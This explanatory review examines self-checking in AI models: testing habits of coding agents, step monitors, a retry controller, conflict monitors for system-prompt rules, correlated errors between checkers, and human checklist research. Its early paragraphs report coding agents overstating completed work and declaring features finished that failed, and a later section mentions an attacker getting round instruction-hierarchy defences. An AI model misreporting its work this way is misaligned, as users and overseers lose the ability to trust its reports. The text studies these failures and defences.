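Current agents differ a lot in how much they test. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) describes a task that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each attempted five times. Opus 5 ran tests an average of 9.2 times per attempt, and Sol 3.6 times. In the examples, after its last change to the code, Opus 5 ran the test for the relevant feature and then the project's full test suite, while Sol stopped once a single targeted test had passed. One task can't show which habit is better. The counts also don't measure how often agents check their work spontaneously, because users and developers often tell coding agents to run tests.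 Measuring that would require tasks in which neither the request nor the agent's standing instructions mention testing.

Agents sometimes stop too early. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) looked at 124 runs that agents ended before their time was up. In 14 of them, the agent had earned at least three-quarters of the available credit but left the task unfinished with plenty of time left. The study concludes that agents overestimate how complete their work is and do too little final checking. In a more extreme case from *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), a Qwen model working on a research task wrote a hypothesis, described what would disprove it, and stopped after about 65 seconds without running an experiment.

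An agent's tests may also cover too little to show that its work is correct. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that some agents' physical simulation programs passed the agents' own checks but failed an independent evaluation. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found that 235 of the false claims it collected, or 69%, overstated what the agent had achieved. In 56 of these, the agent treated an intermediate result or a limited check as proof that everything worked. In another case, an agent passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but had sent its changes to the wrong place.

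Asking a model to check its work doesn't always solve this problem. In a session from *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), a developer asked an agent to verify a feature again, item by item, and confirm that it worked. The agent reported that all ten items were complete. When the developer tried the feature, it failed because the database was missing a column.

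## How should an internal check be built so that it helps?

Anyone who builds a check into a model's work has to decide when it runs, what information the checker gets and what it may change. These choices matter because a check can interrupt sound work, repeat the reasoning that caused a mistake, or replace a right answer with a wrong one.

### How often a flag has to be right

Theron measured how much doubt helps after a wrong step and how much it hurts after a sound one. These two measurements give the break-even precision, the share of a monitor's flags that must fall on real errors for flagging to do more good than harm.

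Suppose a monitor inserts a 10% confidence rating after every step it flags. Let q be the share of flagged steps that are wrong, G the gain in the chance of a right final answer when the flagged step is wrong, and H the loss when it is sound. The average effect of a flag is

qG − (1 − q)H,

which is positive only if

q > H / (G + H).

For Llama-3.1-8B, the gain was 10.2 points and the harm 13.0, so the threshold is 13.0/23.2, or 56%. For Qwen2.5-7B, the gain was 6.3 points and the harm 3.5, which gives about 36%. These are the thresholds for all four models, with and without the rule telling them to re-examine earlier steps when confidence is below 50%:

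| Model | Low rating only | Low rating and rule |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.8% | 27.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.0% | 58.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 67.3% | 81.4% |
| Phi-4 | 44.6% | 20.5% |

Making a model react more strongly to doubt therefore helps some models and hurts others. Phi-4's 20.5% is the least certain figure, because it is based on few solutions and on a harm that was not statistically significant. Training could also change these thresholds. SCoRe, for example, mostly taught a model to change fewer right answers to wrong ones, which would lower H.

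A monitor's precision depends on how common errors are as well as on how good the monitor is. Suppose a monitor catches 60% of wrong steps and flags 10% of sound ones, and 10% of steps are wrong. Out of 1,000 steps, it flags 60 of the 100 wrong ones and 90 of the 900 sound ones, so 40% of its flags are right. That precision is high enough for the flags to help Qwen but not Llama. If each flag fell in a separate solution, the 150 flags would give Qwen about 0.6 more right answers and Llama about 5.6 fewer.

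If 20% of steps were wrong, 60% of the same monitor's flags would be right, and the monitor would help Llama too. If only 5% of steps were wrong, 24% of its flags would be right, and it would harm both models. As with revising finished answers, a check that helps a weak model can harm a strong one.

Theron's thresholds may be too low for some models, because they come from comparing a low rating with an inserted rating of 95% rather than with the model's own ratings. After a wrong step, Llama reached the right answer 13.4% of the time with its own ratings, compared with 10.6% when the inserted rating was 95%. Measured against the model's own ratings, the gain from a low rating is 7.4 points. If a low rating after a sound step still does 13.0 points of harm, Llama's threshold rises to 64%. Qwen's threshold hardly changes. Theron didn't test sound steps with the models' own ratings, so the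 harm relative to those ratings is unknown.

A monitor that judges every step may also interrupt before anything has gone wrong. If it flags 5% of sound steps and the first error comes at step six, it has a 22.6% chance of raising a false alarm before then. A false alarm lowered Llama's accuracy by 13 points on average, so the expected loss would be about 3 points. Theron's estimate of 22.6 points is too pessimistic because it assumes that every false alarm ruins the solution.

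### A controller that decides when to try again

Cao and colleagues avoid judging every step. Their controller is software that runs around a fixed model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and uses the model's confidence to decide whether a problem needs another attempt:

1. Before solving anything, the model rates how likely it is to know the answer and gives a short reason. The instructions forbid it to calculate.
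2. The model solves the problem, rates its confidence in the answer, and explains the rating.
3. A small classifier uses both ratings to accept the answer or order another attempt. Cao and colleagues fitted it beforehand to the model's ratings and results on 100 separate problems.
4. On a new attempt, the model sees its earlier answers, ratings and reasons for the ratings, but not its earlier reasoning. The instructions tell it to try a different method and address the concerns it raised.
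5. If there are several attempts, a fresh copy of the model chooses one. It sees the answers and the reasoning in random order, but no confidence ratings.

The controller hides old reasoning from the next attempt because a model that sees a failed solution tends to follow it. The model still sees the reasons for the ratings, which point to possible problems. The controller also hides the confidence ratings from the final selection, because Sonnet's ratings help identify which problems need more work but not which attempt is best.

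The final copy also has to pick an existing attempt by number. When Cao and colleagues let a model write the final answer freely, it often solved the problem again and gave an answer that none of the attempts contained.

On 1,859 problems in science, programming and visual reasoning, the controller raised accuracy from 48.3% to 56.9%. The table compares it with other ways of spending extra computation on the same model:

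| Method | Accuracy | Average attempts | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 48.3% | 1.0 | $0.29 |
| Self-Refine | 52.4% | 1.5 | $0.45 |
| Budget forcing (adding "Wait") | 51.5% | 1.0 | $0.67 |
| Four attempts, scored by another model | 49.8% | 4.0 | $1.32 |
| Four attempts, combined by a model | 53.7% | 4.0 | $1.42 |
| Controller | 56.9% | 2.4 | $0.78 |

The controller was the most accurate method, and it cost about half as much as always making four attempts. Self-Refine was slightly better value, at about $4 for each additional right answer, compared with $6 for the controller and $21 for the better of the two four-attempt methods. At least one of the controller's attempts was right on 62.2% of the problems, so choosing the wrong attempt lowered its accuracy by about 5 percentage points.

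Nearly all of the benefit came from problems the model was unsure about. Accuracy rose from 16% to 42% on low-confidence problems and from 36% to 55% on medium-confidence ones, but fell from 67% to 64% on high-confidence ones. It also fell on the easiest programming problems, from 95.4% to 94.7%. A controller that never retried a confident answer might have done a little better.

Cao and colleagues tested which parts of the design mattered by removing or replacing them one at a time on a sample of 100 problems. A single attempt solved 44% of the problems.

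| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full controller | 47.0% |
| Random retries, same average number of attempts | 45.7% |
| No rating before solving | 45.0% |
| No information about earlier attempts | 45.0% |
| Final answer chosen by highest confidence | 44.0% |
| No rating after solving | 42.0% |
| Hand-written rule instead of the classifier | 42.0% |
| Earlier reasoning shown to the next attempt | 40.0% |
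| Last attempt always used | 40.0% |

Cao and colleagues conclude that every part of the controller contributes. The order of the results fits that conclusion, but most of the differences amount to only a few problems, and the margin of error for every version except random retries is about ±10 points. Random retries came within 1.3 points of the full controller, so this test is weak evidence that the ratings picked the right problems to retry. The comparison on all 1,859 problems is stronger evidence for the controller as a whole, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings, because the four-attempt methods also differed in what each attempt saw and how the final answer was chosen.

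The same design may not work with other models. Cao and colleagues examined nine models, and only Sonnet 4.6 passed all their tests of discrimination and calibration. Poor calibration is fixable, since a classifier fitted to GPT-OSS's ratings cut its calibration error from 0.41 to 0.06. A classifier can do much less when the ratings barely separate right answers from wrong ones, as with the ratings Gemma 4 gave before solving a problem (AUROC 0.53).

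### Monitors for conflicting instructions

A check that looks for only one kind of failure can be easier to get right. Companies that deploy chatbots set rules in a system message, which takes priority over users' requests. Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, told Gemma 4 31B to respond only in English and then had a user ask for its last reply in French. The model followed the rule 61.7% of the time when one unrelated exchange separated the rule from the request, but never when there were eight. Yet when they asked the model whether the request conflicted with a rule, or whether its reply had broken one, it was almost always right.

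Kariyappa and Suh automated these questions with two monitors. The input monitor runs while the model writes its reply. A second copy of the model reads the same conversation and outputs only whether the latest message conflicts with a higher-priority instruction. If it does, the software discards the reply, adds a warning to the conversation and starts again.

The output monitor checks the model's draft for violations and, if it finds any, has the model revise the draft. It can therefore catch failures that the input monitor can't, where the model reasons correctly about a rule and then breaks it. In one case, a model noted that its reply must not contain a secret code and then included the code.

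An output monitor, which waits for the draft, adds more delay than an input monitor. On ordinary requests to Gemma, the median response time was 46.8 seconds without a monitor, 54.8 seconds with the input monitor (17% longer) and 69.4 seconds with the output monitor (48% longer).

The next table shows how often each monitor detected a conflict in the user's request, and how often it warned of one when there was none. The formatting rules covered things like capital letters and word counts, and the safety rules protected secrets.

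| Model and type of rule | Input monitor: detected | Input monitor: unnecessary | Output monitor: detected | Output monitor: unnecessary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, formatting | 99.6% | 0.2% | 97.6% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, formatting | 98.2% | 12.2% | 88.7% | 13.9% |
| GPT-5.3, formatting | 99.4% | 2.4% | 96.7% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B, safety | 96.1% | 0.1% | 94.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, safety | 79.3% | 0.4% | 73.5% | 20.8% |
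| GPT-5.3, safety | 93.0% | 0.1% | 90.9% | 0.0% |

When conflicts are rare, a small increase in the rate of unnecessary warnings greatly reduces the share of warnings that are justified. If 1% of requests conflicted with a formatting rule, more than 80% of the warnings from Gemma's input monitor would be justified, but only about 8% of those from Sonnet's.

An unnecessary warning may do little damage here, because it only reminds the model to follow rules it should follow anyway. Gemma handled 98.4% of ordinary requests correctly without a monitor, 97.9% with the input monitor and 98.3% with the output monitor. But Gemma's monitors gave almost no unnecessary warnings, so this result doesn't show how much such warnings would harm Sonnet's performance.

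The output monitor reduced violations of the formatting rules by 81% to 99%, depending on the model. It was less effective for Sonnet on the safety rules, partly because it approved refusals that quoted the phrase the model was meant to protect.

Detecting a conflict didn't always prevent a violation. In another test, a simulated attacker kept adjusting its requests to get round the defences, and the input monitor had warned the model in almost all of the attacks that succeeded. As in Theron's experiments, a model can receive a warning and still fail to act on it properly.

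### Assessing the problem first

Some designs put the first check before the model starts work. Oh and Gobet argue that models rarely recover from a poor first approach, so they should assess the problem before choosing how to solve it. Oh (2025), in *Before you ‹think›, monitor*, tested a version of this design with Llama-3.1-8B on 659 GSM8K problems.

The model first rated a problem's difficulty from 0 to 1 without solving it. It then picked one of 20 strategies and wrote a solution. The limit on the solution's length rose with difficulty, from 400 tokens at 0 to 800 at 1. The model then scored its solution on four qualities, such as whether the arithmetic was consistent and whether it answered the question. If the average score was below 0.85, the model rated the difficulty again and wrote another solution, with up to three attempts in total.

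| Method | Accuracy | Time per problem | Average attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Verification | 67.1% | 7.5 s | 1.2 |
| Self-Refine | 68.4% | 7.0 s | 2.0 |
| Assessment first | 75.4% | 9.6 s | 1.3 |

Oh suggests that the assessment improved the first solutions, so fewer needed revision. However, the method also gave the model a list of strategies that GPT-4 had written for GSM8K, and Oh didn't test the list without the assessment. Oh also didn't include a plain single attempt for comparison. Meta reported that this model scored 84.5% on GSM8K with worked examples in the prompt, so all three methods may have done worse than a good prompt with no checking. The idea remains plausible, but this result gives it little support.

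### Rereading in a fresh conversation

As *Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues) describes, many designs add a separate component to judge a model's output. This component isn't necessarily independent, because it may be the same model reading the same conversation, and could then make the same mistake.

The simplest way to increase independence is to have the model check its work in a new conversation that contains only the finished product. Song (2026) tested this in *Cross-Context Review* with 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, each containing five planted errors. The same model reviewed them under four conditions. F1, as before, combines the share of errors found with the share of flags that were correct.

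| Reviewer sees | Errors found | Flags that were right | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The finished product only | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| The whole original conversation | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| The product and the original request | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| The original conversation and a first review | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |

The fresh review was clearly better than a second review in the original conversation, but not significantly better than a single review there. The first version of Song's paper reported an advantage over a single review. Song later excluded one run because most of its recorded findings also appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, so they might not have been the model's output. Without that run, the advantage disappeared. The remaining evidence suggests that repeating a review in the same conversation is a poor use of computation, but it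 doesn't show that the first review needs a new conversation.

An explicit request to check may remove much of the disadvantage of reading one's own work. That would explain why Song's result seems to conflict with Tsui's finding that models correct far more errors in a user's message than in their own replies. Song always asked for a review, and Tsui didn't ask the models to check anything.

A long conversation can also make spontaneous checks less common. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) took nearly finished reasoning, removed the last 64 tokens, and had the model rewrite that part with different amounts of other text in the prompt. When the prompt contained extra text, even just 128 tokens, the model was more likely to stop reasoning and used fewer words associated with checking. This doesn't necessarily mean it caught fewer errors, since most such checks only confirm what the model has written.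 Still, a system that relies on spontaneous checks may behave differently in a long conversation than it did in short tests.

### Mistakes that a model repeats

A fresh conversation can't help if the model makes the same mistake every time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defined a self-consistent error as a wrong answer that 15 further samples all matched in meaning. Larger models made far fewer other errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more.

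Common ways of detecting errors did much worse on these. The table shows AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B on science questions:

| Method | Self-consistent errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between samples | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Model's own judgment of whether the answer is true | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Probe on the model's activations | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| The same probe plus one on a second model's activations | 0.87 | 0.94 |

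Disagreement between samples can't reveal self-consistent errors, because the samples all agree. Activations from a second model helped because models often don't share these errors. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same one in only 9.6% of cases.

A second model can help even if it comes from the same developer. In a test on Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors, the model's own probe had an AUROC of 0.83. Adding a small Llama model raised this to 0.85, a large Qwen model to 0.87, and a large Llama model to 0.88. The second model's size seems to have mattered more than its family.

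### Mistakes that two checkers share

How often two checkers miss the same error depends on how often each one fails and on how far their failures coincide. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate the chance that both accept a false claim as

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁))√(p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which the checkers accept false claims and ρ is the correlation between their errors.

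Suppose one checker accepts 10% of false claims and another accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, 0.5% of false claims pass both checkers. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, about 2.5% pass both, five times as many. The worst case is 5%, when the weaker checker catches nothing that the better one misses.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models by training probes to read from each model's activations whether a claim was true. Pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% with one kind of probe, and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. Choosing a more accurate checker will often help more than choosing one from a different family. However, these models judged fixed claims. A model judging another's reasoning might be swayed by it, which would make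 shared errors more common.

Contradictions can reveal some shared errors even when nobody knows the right answers. If two checkers both accept that 61 is larger than 72 and also that 61 is smaller than 72, both are wrong about one of the claims. This test misses checkers that are consistently wrong, such as two that both accept the first claim and reject the second.

In some subjects, models share mistakes far more often than Tan and colleagues' 9.6% suggests. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 87% covers only models that answered incorrectly, and a multiple-choice question has few wrong options.

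A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of these legal questions right, while the best single model got 90.5% right. The study attributes the vote's lower accuracy to shared errors, but giving weaker models an equal vote probably contributed. At least one model gave the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote didn't always select it.

Better models may not solve this problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated between accurate models and between models from the same developer.

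Adding more checkers also helps less than the correlation between pairs would suggest. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models the same 330 competition mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems (5.2%), although the correlations between pairs predicted only 2.1% to 2.3%. No vote among these models could have solved those 17. That is a small number of problems, however, and some may have had faulty answer keys, which would make every model appear to fail.

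### How engineers allow for dependence

Safety engineers face the same problem when one person checks another's work. In 1983, Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann published a handbook for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission on a method called THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction. It estimates how likely a second action is to fail once the first has failed, using five levels of dependence. N is the failure rate of the second action alone:

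| Dependence | Chance of a second failure | If N = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 1% |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 6.0% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 15.1% |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 50.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% |

If two checks each miss 1% of errors and are independent, both miss 1 error in 10,000. Under high dependence, the second misses 50.5% of the errors the first missed, so both miss about 1 in 200. The second check still roughly halves the number of missed errors, but someone who assumed independence would expect a hundredfold reduction.

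THERP's levels are easy to compare with the correlations between models. If two checkers have the same error rate N, Gorbett and colleagues' formula implies that the second fails after the first with probability

N + ρ(1 − N).

Low, moderate and high dependence therefore correspond to correlations of 0.05, 0.14 and 0.5. The average correlations of 0.26 and 0.36 fall between moderate and high. At those correlations, a second checker that misses 1% of errors overall would miss roughly 27% to 37% of the errors the first checker missed.

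In THERP, an analyst chooses the level of dependence between two tasks by considering whether the same person does both, how close together they are in time and place, and whether they rely on the same cues, among other factors. By these criteria, a model that rereads its own reasoning straight after writing it would have at least high dependence. The levels come from expert judgment, so they are more useful as a warning against assuming independence than as precise predictions.

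### Checklists and second checkers

A prompt to check can make a large difference to how well people perform. Arriaga and colleagues (2013) had 17 operating-room teams handle 106 simulated emergencies, such as a cardiac arrest, with or without a checklist for that emergency. The teams missed 6% of the essential steps with the checklist and 23% without it. They presumably knew most of the steps already, so the extra omissions without the checklist resemble a production deficiency.

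The effects on real patients are less certain. Haynes and colleagues (2009) introduced a surgical checklist in eight hospitals around the world, and deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients. Because they compared patients before and after the change, other improvements could have contributed. When 101 hospitals in Ontario adopted surgical checklists, deaths barely changed, going from 0.71% to 0.65% (Urbach and colleagues, 2014). In a randomised trial in two Norwegian hospitals, Haugen and colleagues (2015) found that complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5% of operations, with no significant change in deaths overall.

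People who are given a checklist may not use it. Weiss and colleagues (2011) studied two teams in an intensive care unit that had the same checklist for their daily rounds. On one team, a doctor spoke up whenever the others overlooked an item, and 10.0% of that team's patients died in hospital, compared with 20.8% of the other's. The study was small and not randomised, so the true effect is probably much smaller. In a randomised trial in 118 Brazilian intensive care units, a package that included both a checklist and prompting did not significantly reduce deaths (32.9% against 34.8%).

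The evidence on double-checking is similarly mixed. Douglass and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned 43 pairs of nurses to check medication in a simulation, with either one or both nurses checking. They caught a wrong vial 54% of the time with one nurse checking and 100% of the time with both, but caught a wrong dose only 9% and 33% of the time. In an earlier hospital trial, Kruse and colleagues (1992) found about 3.0 medication errors per 1,000 doses with one nurse checking and 2.1 with two.

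In practice, a second check is often not independent. Westbrook and colleagues (2021) watched nurses give more than 5,000 doses of medication in a children's hospital. Where the rules required a double check, more than nine in ten were "primed", meaning the first nurse told the second something that could influence the result, such as the dose they had calculated. These required checks were not clearly associated with fewer errors.

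The lesson about priming also applies to models. A checker that has to work out the dose, or the product of 16 and 24, before seeing the proposed answer can't simply agree with it. Cao and colleagues' controller partly follows this principle, hiding old reasoning from the next attempt but still showing the old answers. Hiding information helps less with a model than with a nurse, because a second copy of the model has the same weights and may make the same mistake without seeing the first answer, whereas a second nurse has different training and experience.

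People struggle to carry out a check every time because they get tired, rush, or defer to senior colleagues. Software can run a model's check on every request, so the main lesson of the checklist trials, that people need prompting, is the easiest to apply to models. Writing a list that works for models is harder. A surgical team checking whether it has given an antibiotic is unlikely to raise a false alarm, but an item such as "look for missing premises" also leads models to object to sound reasoning. The items most worth copying have a definite answer, such as whether a program passes its tests or whether dividing 364 by 24 gives 16.
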